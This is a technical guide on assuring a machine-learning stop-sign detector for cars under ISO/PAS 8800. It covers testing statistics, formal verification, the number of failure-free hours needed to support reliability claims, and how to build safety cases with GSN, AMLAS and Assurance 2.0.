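The draft third edition would allow class II networks that also meet TS 22440. ISO/IEC plans to include requirements on methods, techniques and architectures in Part 1 of that specification. The 2010 edition has no such requirements for learned components. A team with a deep network would first have to show that known methods can reduce the network's risk enough to keep it out of class III.

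### The development log and the choice of network

Hawkins starts from a network that a team had trained for an autonomous truck, because adapting its weights takes less time and computing than training from scratch. He argues that the two vehicles encounter scenes similar enough for this to be safe. The team also uses image mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and a schedule that varies how much each training step changes the weights. A development log records these choices, the reasons for them and the improvements the team observed.

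The log should also record which data the truck's network was trained on. A truck's camera may sit much higher than a car's, so signs will appear at different angles. If the truck's training images include signs that are also in the car's test data, this can inflate the network's test score, and a search of the car's own datasets won't reveal the overlap.

The team trains many candidates and keeps those that meet the performance and robustness requirements on the internal test data. Hawkins then selects a Pareto optimal candidate, meaning that any candidate better on one kind of error is worse on the other. The invented candidates below illustrate this with the original limits of 5 percent for missed frames and 1 percent for false detections.

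| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Empty frames with a false sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 1.4% | Rejected: too many false signs |
| B | 4.0% | 0.8% | Pareto optimal |
| C | 4.6% | 0.4% | Pareto optimal |
| D | 4.8% | 0.9% | Rejected: B and C are better on both measures |

Several models can be Pareto optimal, as B and C are here, although Hawkins describes the Pareto optimal model as the one with the best trade-off. The team has to choose between them by considering how each kind of error affects the car. If a map already supplies most of the signs the camera misses, C may be safer because it causes less needless braking. The log should give this reason so that anyone who later removes the map knows to reconsider the choice.

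Picking the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. A balanced dataset of 52,000 images has about 1,200 stop signs, so setting aside a fifth for the internal test provides 240. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true detection rate of 95 percent and make unrelated errors. The typical candidate would miss 12 of the 240 signs, but the luckiest would probably miss only four or five and score about 98 percent. Real candidates make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect, but the team still can't use the winning score as evidence of how well the network will perform. The team needs to test the winner on images that played no part in the selection.

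## Verifying the component and the system

Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers verification and validation, starting with tests of the selected network on new images. Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis of any failures found in those tests.

According to Hawkins, clause 12 requires evidence that the AI system meets its AI safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it does nothing unintended. The second requirement is open-ended because nobody can list everything a stop-sign detector should ignore, such as red umbrellas and adverts for driving schools. The team first tests the components that can run alone, then the integrated AI system. Finally, it confirms that the system still meets its safety requirements as part of the vehicle. The work products are a verification report, the integrated AI system and a validation report.

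### Test cases and pass marks

Clause 12 takes its four methods for deriving test cases from the software part of ISO 26262. All of them are useful for a network, but each has a weakness there that it doesn't have with ordinary code. The examples are invented.

| Method | Test for the stop-sign detector | Weakness for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | Film signs at every distance up to 80 metres | The requirement doesn't define a stop sign in terms of pixels |
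| Equivalence classes | Treat all signs that are 10% covered as one class and test a few | The network may find a sign with a leaf over the S and miss one with a leaf over the O |
| Boundary values | Place signs at 79, 80 and 81 metres | Programmers often slip at boundaries, but no line of the network's code mentions 80 metres |
| Error guessing | Combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign | People guess what would confuse people, and a network may fail on a clean sign with a small sticker |

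Testing by equivalence classes loses the most value when applied to neural networks. If a conventional program handles one speed between 0 and 40 mph correctly, it probably handles the others, since the same lines of code run for all of them. Testers can't assume this of a neural network, so they need many images from each class.

Clause 12 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case. In conventional software, a single failed test points to a fault that someone must fix. Werling and colleagues object that ISO 26262 wasn't designed for components that always make some errors. A detector that is allowed to miss 5 percent of frames doesn't fail because it missed one. It makes more sense to treat a group of images as one test case and set a pass mark for the group, such as a minimum number of signs found out of 1,000 in heavy rain.

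Groups without images are easy to overlook. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, describe software that links each requirement to its test results and reports any requirement without a linked test as inconclusive, never as a pass. They tried it on the software's own 36 requirements and 449 tests. That software is very different from a car's perception system, but the rule suits the detector well. A combination such as a damaged sign in heavy rain in the dark should count as inconclusive until somebody has tested it.

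### Why testers should build their own dataset

In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification dataset. One reason is that developers adjust the network after looking at its mistakes, so the images they study can shape the network even if it was never trained on them.

Independent testers also interpret the requirements for themselves. Suppose the developers decided not to count stop signs painted on the road, but never wrote this down. Testers will expose the disagreement if they include painted signs, but they will miss it if they reuse the developers' labels, which already reflect that decision.

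Independence is harder to maintain after a failed test. If the developers correct the network using the images it missed and run the same test again, the test set has become development data. Using fresh images for each attempt helps, but a network can still pass by luck if the team tries enough times. Suppose a network falls just short of its limit and has a 5 percent chance of passing each fresh test. After 20 attempts without improvement, the chance that it has passed at least once is 64 percent. The verification report should therefore say how many attempts the team made.

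Even when different people develop and test a network, their data may overlap. Hawkins's testers alter existing photographs where they can't obtain real ones, and if those photographs came from the development set, the network may already have learned the scenes. For a car that will drive in Britain, the testers would do better to film British roads, including roadworks, and use altered images only for conditions they can't find. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the level of technical and organisational independence a critical system needs depends on how serious a failure would be.

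### What 960 correct out of 1,000 shows

Suppose the testers photograph 1,000 different stop signs, chosen at random from the roads where the car will drive, and the network finds 960. That is 96 percent, but a network that finds only 95 percent of signs could score 960 by luck. The chance that it would miss 40 or fewer is:

P(40 misses or fewer) = Σₖ₌₀⁴⁰ C(1000, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.08

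The team can claim 95 percent confidence only if this chance is at most 5 percent, so 960 just fails. An exact binomial bound expresses the same result by giving the lowest detection rate that the test supports.

| Signs found | Lowest rate supported with 95% confidence | Shows at least 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 | 93.7% | No |
| 960 of 1,000 | 94.8% | No |
| 962 of 1,000 | 95.0% | Yes, barely |
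| 9,600 of 10,000 | 95.7% | Yes |

These figures assume independent trials, which successive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 frames last about 33 seconds and may show very few signs. If each sign appears in *m* frames, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same sign, then *n* frames are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

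If a test uses 25 frames of each of 40 signs, and results for frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 frames provide as much information as about 77 independent trials. A score of 96 percent on 77 trials supports a detection rate of only about 90 percent. If the network always finds a sign in all its frames or in none, the test is equivalent to only 40 independent trials.

The limit of 0.90 on mean average precision needs a different calculation because that score isn't a simple count of successes. The team can draw signs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. Each time it draws a sign, it should include all of that sign's frames, or it will again treat near-identical images as separate evidence.

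### The haze result and real fog

Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for the car's sensors, and wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find how much of each disturbance makes the network fail. They add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images. The selected network keeps the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

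The result establishes that this alteration, applied to these test images, doesn't bring the score below the limit. Translating it into fog takes another step. A common haze model blends every pixel with the same white or grey, so that at 0.5 half of each pixel's value comes from the scene and half from the haze. In real fog, the share of light that survives depends on distance:

share of light from the sign = e^(−3*d*/*V*)

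Here *d* is the distance to the sign and *V* is the visibility, meaning the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. Assuming the 0.5 corresponds to losing half the light, the next table shows how close the car must be before the sign is within the tested range. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car could then stop, with one second to react and braking of 3 metres per second squared, as before.

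| Visibility | Distance at which haze is 0.5 | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 350 metres | 81 metres | 43 mph |
| 200 metres | 46 metres | 31 mph |
| 100 metres | 23 metres | 20 mph |
| 50 metres | 12 metres | 13 mph |

The requirement to detect signs from 80 metres therefore has support only where visibility is about 350 metres or more. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of about 0.91, far outside the tested range. The result could still support a rule that the car slows down as visibility falls, provided something on the car can measure visibility.

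Even that rule needs evidence from real fog. Fog also scatters the car's headlights back into the camera and blurs edges, and a uniform blend reproduces neither effect. The earlier warning about synthetic rain applies here because Hawkins's training data also contain artificial fog. The testers could photograph signs in fog of measured density and compare the scores on those photographs with the scores on images with artificial haze and the same loss of light.

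The comparison with human drivers needs a separate experiment, because a score of 0.90 doesn't measure how well people do. Drivers would have to look at the same scenes for the same amount of time as the car's camera and report which ones contain a stop sign.

### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks some values in a range, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them. For example, it might prove that a network detects the sign in one photograph at every haze level from 0 to 0.5.

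The simplest verification method can fail to prove something true about a network. For example, a toy network might take a single input *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. One unit computes max(0, 1 − *x*), another computes max(0, *x*), and the network reports a stop sign if their sum exceeds 0.85. The sum is always exactly 1, so the network always reports the sign. But the simplest method adds the two units' ranges, each 0.4 to 0.6, and concludes only that the sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Because that range includes values below 0.85, the method can't prove that the network always reports the sign.

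The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at 0.5. In each half, one unit lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.6, so the sum is at least 0.9, which completes the proof. Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs creates about a million cases. Engineers working with large networks often have to choose between checking small ranges and using methods that are sometimes inconclusive even when the network is correct.

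Arief and colleagues describe formal verification as strong evidence for specific properties. Suppose a verifier proves that the network finds the sign in 950 of 1,000 photographs at every haze level up to 0.5. The proof removes any doubt about untested haze levels in that range for those 950 signs. But the team still has only a sample of signs, so the same binomial bound applies, and the result supports a rate of 93.7 percent for signs in general.

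A proof that the output doesn't change also holds when the output is wrong. The network might classify a no-entry sign as a stop sign at every haze level, and the proof would still be valid. No one can prove that the network finds every stop sign either, because the verifier would need a definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

DeepCert was presented in 2021 as a method for image classifiers, which label a picture. A stop-sign detector must also place a box correctly around the sign, and a proof about the label doesn't cover that. The proof also holds only for the arithmetic the verifier assumed, so the team has to show that the arithmetic on the car's computer stays close enough to it.

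### From the component to the vehicle

Clause 12 requires the team to plan the steps for combining the AI components, and to verify that the result follows the architecture and meets the AI safety requirements. Components that pass their own tests can still miss a requirement when combined. Suppose the network finds signs in 96 percent of the frames it receives, but the image-preparation software rejects 2 percent of frames as too noisy. If the rejected frames are otherwise typical, the system finds signs in only 94.1 percent of all frames, below the required 95. The team then has to fix the preparation software or show that the car responds safely to rejected frames.

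The tracking database has limited room, so it needs a separate test at a junction crowded with parked cars, pedestrians and signs. Tests on photographs of single signs would not detect that the database discards some signs when it is full.

Validation can fail even when verification succeeds. For example, a stop sign may stand just over the brow of a hill, hidden from the camera until the car is 50 metres away. The network detects it immediately, and its average performance across all signs meets the requirement. But at 40 mph the car needs about 71 metres to stop comfortably. The remedy may be a map or a lower speed, since the hill would block the camera's view however good the network was.

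Teams can't stage every dangerous scene on a test track, so they also use simulation. ISO gives the choice between virtual and physical testing its own subclause in clause 12, adapting ideas from TR 5469. To judge whether a simulation is credible, a team can repeat some physical tests in it and compare the results one by one. Suppose it does this for 200 approaches to a stop sign:

| | Found on the track | Missed on the track |
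|---|---|---|
| **Found in simulation** | 182 | 8 |
| **Missed in simulation** | 8 | 2 |

The network misses 5 percent of signs both in simulation and on the track, but the simulation reproduced only two of the ten misses on the track. Because the totals match while most of the individual misses differ, the team has little basis for trusting the simulation in weather or at speeds that it hasn't checked on the track. Running a million simulated approaches would nearly eliminate the sampling error but wouldn't correct this mismatch.

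The choice of scenarios matters for both kinds of test. According to Huang (2025), in *ISO Issues Self-Driving Test Standard After China-Led Project*, ISO 34505, a 2025 standard for automated driving, covers evaluating scenarios by measures such as frequency, complexity and hazard. A team could use these measures to decide which rare scenarios to test on a track.

### Analysing the failures

Clause 13 includes safety analysis based on test results. If a network misses 40 of 1,000 signs, the team should look for what the misses have in common. Perhaps 60 of the signs had a low sun behind them, and the network missed 18 of these. Its miss rate is 30 percent in low sun and 2.3 percent otherwise. If the team has looked through dozens of groupings, some will look bad by chance, so it should confirm the pattern on new images before redesigning anything.

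A car can behave dangerously even when its network makes no mistake in any single frame. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers look for control actions that would be dangerous if the system omitted them, gave them at the wrong time or ended them too soon. For instance, the car starts to brake for a stop sign, a van then hides the sign, the software drops the sign from the database, and the car releases the brakes.

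Hawkins lists several responses to verification results: further requirements, changes to the design, more data, or a new agreement with the vehicle's engineers. To reduce misses in low sun, the team might first add training images and test again. If the miss rate stays at 30 percent, the team would have to ask for another sensor.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

A detection rate of 95 percent is within reach of an ordinary test. The rates that matter for the whole car are much harder to demonstrate. If failures occur at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*pT*). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 0.05, which gives:

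*T* ≈ 3/*p*

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | One car, day and night | 1,000 cars, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure lengthens the test in the first row from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. A car whose true failure rate equals the limit has a 5 percent chance of completing the original test without a failure, while a car whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance. The maker therefore needs a car much safer than it claims to have a good chance of proving the claim.

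By the same rule, verifying the target assumed earlier, one missed sign in 200,000, would require testing 600,000 different signs without a miss. Werling and colleagues use the term "Approval Trap" for when a company builds a car first and then relies only on test driving to prove that it is safe.

Two papers from 1993 argued that the difficulty is fundamental. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that black-box testing would take too long for software that must fail less often than about once in 10 million hours. They also rejected the main alternatives. Models that extrapolate from the faults already found would need impractical amounts of testing too. Combining several versions of a program gives a very low calculated failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and nobody could test long enough to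 confirm that they do at such rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe after watching a system run without failure. If that person starts with no strong opinion, treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after *T* failure-free hours:

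chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

If the only evidence is a test in which the system ran for 30,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 30,000 without failure is only 50 percent. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of other evidence, including a good development process and experience with earlier products, and found none strong enough to support claims of extremely high reliability.

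These arguments concern what anyone can know about a system. A car that fails once in a billion hours may well exist, but its maker could not prove it this way.

### Ways to reduce the testing

The system's architecture can reduce testing the most. In the earlier example, a digital map supplied all but one stop sign in 1,000, so the camera could miss one in 200. Testers can support that figure with about 600 signs and no misses, instead of 600,000. Werling and colleagues' three-sensor design reduces testing in a similar way.

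The saving depends on the map and the camera failing independently, so the 600 signs should be ones missing from the map, such as temporary signs at roadworks. Butler and Finelli's objection applies with less force here because the failure rates of a map and a camera are high enough to measure, including how often both fail together on the same type of sign.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend architectural safeguards for much the same reason. They write that black-box methods such as random testing give "very low confidence" in learned components, and suggest adding strongly assured guards or diverse backups. They add that diversity probably improves safety more than it improves anyone's ability to demonstrate it. A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is rarely true for a missed stop sign, because checking that a junction has no stop sign is about as hard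 as looking for one.

The second possibility is to use prior evidence. Werling and colleagues start by treating every failure probability as equally likely, so a sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials gets an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,002. A team with good reasons to expect fewer failures could start by assuming that low failure probabilities are more likely, but it might also choose an assumption that makes the product look safer than it is.

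Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers including Littlewood, Strigini and Bloomfield later developed, limits this temptation. The team states only the part of its belief that it can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Suppose the team is confident to a degree θ, before testing, that the car is at least ten times better than the limit *p*. The worst case is that the car is exactly ten times better if the team is right, and just over the limit if it is wrong. After *T* failure-free hours, the remaining doubt is:

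doubt = (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*) / [θe^(−*pT*/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*)]

For a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours, a team that starts 90 percent confident that the limit is met needs about 8,300 hours to reduce its doubt to 5 percent. A team that starts 80 percent confident needs about 17,300 hours, and one that starts 50 percent confident needs about 32,700, slightly more than with the simple rule. Prior evidence therefore has to be strong to reduce the hours needed. Even at 90 percent, a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour still takes 8.3 million hours, and the team has to explain the basis for its initial confidence.

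Staged deployment lets a maker put the first cars on sale before proving everything. The maker might start with a few supervised cars at low speed and expand as failure-free hours accumulate. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30,000 hours without a failure give a 95 percent chance that the next 1,500 will also be failure-free, so a small next step can be reasonable. But the formula gives only a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 30 million hours without a failure. Unless other evidence points to a very low failure rate, the maker should expect a failure before then. The early stages need a driver, a low speed or some other protection that keeps the first failure from killing someone. The accumulated hours count as evidence only if later cars use the same software on similar roads.

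### The Chinese-led project on quantitative indicators

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves teams to choose most of these numbers, but a new project may supply some. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reported on 8 September that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars. Chinese and American experts will lead the project, with participants from countries including Germany, France and Japan. The standard is meant to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk, from safety analysis and testing to monitoring on the road. It also covers system architecture, model design, hardware and datasets.

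The report quotes Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, as saying that the failure rate may be at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Li presents this as a familiar measure for automated driving as a whole. The project would divide this limit among AI subsystems in different scenarios, so a stop-sign detector could use only part of it. If five subsystems shared it equally, each could fail at most once per 50,000 hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take 150,000 failure-free hours per subsystem.

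Li doesn't define "incident". It can hardly mean a severe injury, because one per 10,000 hours would be about 670 times the rate that Werling and colleagues give for human drivers. If it means any failure of the driving system, the limit could be reasonable, provided very few failures hurt anyone. The limit would still be looser than the earlier stop-sign target of one missed sign in 200,000, which is one in 40,000 hours at five signs an hour.

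The project's number is uncertain because the announcement gives none and doesn't name ISO. The closest match by title is ISO/AWI TR 25026, which began on 2 June 2026 under ISO's working group on safety and AI in road vehicles, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Neither description mentions the other project. TR 25026 is also due to be a Technical Report, which couldn't impose a failure rate, whereas the announcement refers to concrete requirements.

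The limits could instead be included in the new ISO 8800 series. Its first two parts were proposals in February and became registered projects on 7 October 2026. ISO plans to publish both as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers only terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will leave detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts.

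## Building the safety case

By the end of testing, the team has test reports, datasets, a development log and a list of known weaknesses. The safety case has to explain why these documents, taken together, show that the stop-sign detector is safe enough for British roads, because none of them does. Teams often write it last, but ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 2* (2022), the international standard for structuring assurance cases, recommends starting at the earliest stage of the life cycle. A team that writes "our images represent British roads" in the first week will notice that it has no British images while there is still time to film some.

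### The procedure

1. State a bounded top claim. Nobody can check "the detector is safe", but people can check "the detector meets its three allocated safety requirements on UK roads at up to 40 mph".
2. Record the context and the assumptions. The context settles what the words mean, for example whether a hand-held sign counts as a stop sign. An assumption is a claim that the team relies on without supporting it.
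3. Divide the claim into smaller claims, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly.
4. Justify each division by explaining why the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are.
5. Attach evidence to the lowest claims, and write down what that evidence covers.
6. Look for anything that would defeat each step, including facts that nobody has yet checked.
7. Record the doubt that remains, who accepted it and why.

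Teams easily skip the fourth step because a division often looks complete when it isn't. Suppose a team divides "the detector works in all weather" into claims about rain, fog and glare, and supports all three with good tests. The original claim is still unsupported, because it also covers snow. If the team has to write "rain, fog and glare are the only weather that affects the camera", somebody will probably notice that snow is missing.

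Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, describe building a safety case as a series of questions that an engineer asks at each level. The engineer first asks "What do I want to claim?", "How can I prove this?" and "What doubts do I have?", then asks how the design addresses those doubts and what evidence there is. It makes sense to ask about the design before the evidence, because a doubt about performance in low sun may call for a second sensor rather than another test report.

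### Goal Structuring Notation

Most engineers draw the argument as a diagram as well as writing it out. Many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a different shape for each part of the argument.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The network finds stop signs in fog |
| Strategy (how the argument divides a goal) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each density of fog |
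| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Test report on foggy images |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Definition of "light", "medium" and "dense" fog |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The camera lens is clean |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Density is what determines how much of the sign the camera can see |
| Undeveloped goal | Diamond below the goal | Nobody has yet argued for dense fog |

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a solid-headed arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs from a goal to its context, assumptions or justifications. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites the third version of the GSN community standard, dated 2021.

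A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram makes a missing branch of the argument easy to see, but it shows weak and strong test reports with the same circle. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note that GSN offers little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that people sometimes use it only to document decisions they have already made. They add that other notations have the same limits.

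### The structure in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2

ISO/IEC/IEEE sets requirements for the structure of an assurance case but doesn't require a particular notation. A case has a main field for the top claim and the argument for it, an evidence field for the items of evidence, and a report field for an introduction for readers. A case is incomplete if any part of the argument is still a placeholder.

Each item of evidence has four parts, and filling them in for Hawkins's haze result shows why they are useful:

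- The artefact is the verification report, which gives the network's score at each level of haze.
- The scope is the set of test images with artificial haze from 0 to 0.5.
- The uncertainty includes the small number of signs in the test and any errors in their labels.
- The assumptions include that the car's camera produces images like these.

Once somebody has written "artificial haze" under scope, it becomes harder to cite the report later as evidence about fog.

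The standard defines an assurance case as a "convincing and sound argument", and an argument is sound only if its premises are true and make the conclusion certain. Test results alone can't make the conclusion certain. A network that finds 962 of 1,000 signs in a test might still find fewer than 95 percent of all signs. The team can fix the argument by adding the premise that testers chose the signs at random from the roads the car will use, which is often the weakest part of the argument, and by claiming only that the test supports a rate of 95 percent with 95 percent confidence.

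The standard does not set requirements for the quality of a safety case's contents. A case could therefore conform fully even if its evidence is poor, though a reviewer would at least know where to look for the problem.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps a team work out what to argue about a neural network, which a general safety case structure doesn't do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own claims and evidence.

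| Stage | What the team produces | What the argument gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements allocated to the learned component | The top claim, that the component satisfies these requirements in its defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that a model can meet or fail, and the results of validating them | Reasons why a model that meets them will satisfy the allocated requirements |
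| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, and the results of checking them | Reasons why the data suit the model's requirements |
| 4. Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | Reasons for the design and training choices, and the first evidence of performance |
| 5. Verification | Results on the verification data, and a log of how the team obtained them | Evidence from data that the developers did not use |
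| 6. Deployment | Results of tests in the complete system, and a log of erroneous behaviour | Evidence that the component still satisfies its allocated requirements once it is in the system |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a pedestrian detector. The stage 1 requirement is that the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Stage 2 turns this into a limit on the boxes the model draws, which may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

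The stage 2 argument has to show that this limit is strict enough. If the car judges distance by apparent height, a box 10 percent too tall makes a pedestrian 50 metres away seem about 4.5 metres closer. The team has to explain why the car can tolerate that error. The team also needs other requirements, because a box of the right size can still be in the wrong place.

Teams may go through the stages several times, since a failed verification can send them back to the data or to the requirements themselves.

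The top claim rests on an explicit assumption that the allocated requirements are correct. Under AMLAS, the safety case for the whole system must support that assumption. This dependency is serious for the stop-sign detector, because finding signs in 95 percent of frames doesn't guarantee that the rate of missed signs stays within the permitted limit. Even if every step of the AMLAS argument is correct, the car might still drive through too many stop signs.

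AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system generates its own data as it acts, so in stage 3 the team produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of datasets. Much of the argument about data then concerns whether the simulator behaves like the real world. In the paper's example, a delivery vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

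Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for focusing on development rather than operation, and for relying on manual work with little tool support. The reliance on manual work matters more as models change more often, since each retraining can affect evidence from stages 3 to 6.

### Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety argument, which ISO calls an assurance argument, for every AI system it covers. Clause 8 sets general requirements for the argument and addresses its context, its categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. The top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, so the context has to include the vehicle-level criterion for unreasonable risk.

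The evidence comes largely from the work products of the other clauses. For the stop-sign detector, it is convenient to sort it by what it is about:

- Evidence about the requirements includes the input space definition and the justification for each limit.
- Evidence about the data includes the dataset safety analysis and the results of checking labels.
- Evidence about design and training includes the architecture and the development log.
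- Evidence about behaviour includes test results, analysis of failures and, later, records from cars on the road.

Only evidence about behaviour shows directly how well the detector works, and it covers only the conditions tested or encountered so far. Other kinds of evidence give reasons to expect similar performance in other conditions. A good development log can't make up for a failed test. But if the detector passes and the reviewer has no information about the training data, the reviewer can't judge how far the result extends.

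Quantitative evidence also depends on qualitative reasoning. A detection rate is weak evidence about the car until someone has argued convincingly that the tested signs resemble those in Cornwall or central Glasgow.

To help with evaluation, an ISO annex gives an example argument for supervised learning. In the August 2024 draft, the annex includes "assurance claim points", which are places where the author adds a separate argument for trusting one part of the main argument. It gives one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. A reviewer of the stop-sign argument might ask for claim points on the assumption that drivers keep the lens clean, the inference from test signs to all signs, and the accuracy of the labels in the verification data. The annex is not binding, so a team may use another method. ISO also provides for periodic re-evaluation once the cars are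 in use.

### The stop-sign argument as a claim tree

The tree below arranges the evidence from Hawkins's example roughly in the order of the AMLAS stages. The speed limit comes from the earlier calculation of stopping distances.

- Claim 1: The detector meets its allocated safety requirements on UK roads at up to 40 mph.
  - Assumption: These requirements keep the car within its permitted rate of missed signs.
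  - Claim 1.1: Any network that meets the two model requirements also meets the three allocated safety requirements.
    - Evidence: the calculation that relates the overlap of boxes to distance in metres.
  - Claim 1.2: The selected network meets both model requirements.
    - Claim 1.2.1: The data represent UK roads in every viable combination of the six environmental features.
      - Evidence: checks on the German images and on the synthetic images that fill gaps.
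    - Claim 1.2.2: The team made sound choices in training and selecting the network.
      - Evidence: the development log and the internal test results.
    - Claim 1.2.3: The network meets both requirements on images from independent testers.
      - Evidence: the verification results, including those for haze levels up to 0.5.
  - Claim 1.3: The network performs equally well on the car's computer and within the complete AI system.
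    - Evidence: none yet.

Claim 1 follows if claims 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are all true. Claim 1.3 has no support because Hawkins's example ends with verification of the component, so this case is incomplete under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2. The tests of the tracking database and the car's computer would go under claim 1.3.

The test in claim 1.2.3 doesn't cover every combination of conditions, so claims 1.2.1 and 1.2.2, about data and training, support the conclusion that the network also meets its requirements in the conditions the test leaves out. If a network with poor training data still met its requirements, a test that covered every combination would prove it.

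### Three attacks on the argument

A critic can attack this argument at three points without running any new tests. The table shows which kinds of response would work.

| Attack | New evidence | Narrower claim | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images come from Germany | Works, if the network finds enough signs on British roads | No use, because the car is for Britain | A map makes the car less dependent on the network, but doesn't support the claim |
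| 0.90 is an average | Works, if the results also pass three separate limits | No use, because the average doesn't guarantee the safety requirements | Necessary if the network fails one of the limits |
| Haze is not fog | Works for the densities of real fog that the team tests | Works only if the car can tell when it is in fog | Measuring visibility and slowing down makes the narrower claim usable |

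The German images undermine claim 1.2.1, and claim 1.2.3 as well if the testers made their own images by altering German photographs. The obvious fix is to use images of British roads, but the team must decide how many it needs. If the network finds all of 59 randomly chosen British signs, that supports a detection rate of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, a test this small would probably fail a network that is good enough, because a network with a true rate of 97 percent would have only a one in six chance of finding all 59. With 1,000 signs and up to 38 misses allowed, the same network would pass more than nine times in ten.

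The averaged metric undermines claim 1.1, and scoring more images the same way wouldn't help. The team should replace the claim with one based on the three separate limits recommended earlier. The team may not need new images, since it can recalculate the results from the network's existing outputs at the cut-off the car will use. If the network fails the distance limit, the team will need a map or another sensor.

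Evidence from artificial haze doesn't support claim 1.2.3 in real fog. Photographs of signs in real fog would, but the team has to wait for the weather. The team could instead narrow claim 1 to exclude fog, but it would then need to support a new claim, that the car recognises fog and responds safely. A written limit in the owner's manual wouldn't support that claim, because fog can form in the middle of a journey, so narrowing claim 1 also requires a change to the car's design.

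### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's more rigorous form of the safety case, includes objections like this critic's in the argument itself, as "defeaters". A defeater states a reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For example, "British hedges hide signs in ways the German images don't show" would be a defeater of claim 1.2.1. The team must refute it with evidence, change the design or the claim so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as a residual risk.

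The method also restricts how an argument can move from one claim to the next. Chen and colleagues list five building blocks and describe side claims as statements that justify a step. The examples here are invented.

| Building block | Step in the argument | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make an abstract claim specific | "Safe at stop signs" becomes "misses at most one sign in 200,000" | This rate keeps injuries within the permitted level |
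| Substitution: replace a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | Performance on the car's computer becomes performance on the training computer | The two computers give nearly the same outputs |
| Decomposition: divide a claim | All weather becomes clear weather, rain, fog and glare | No other weather affects the camera |
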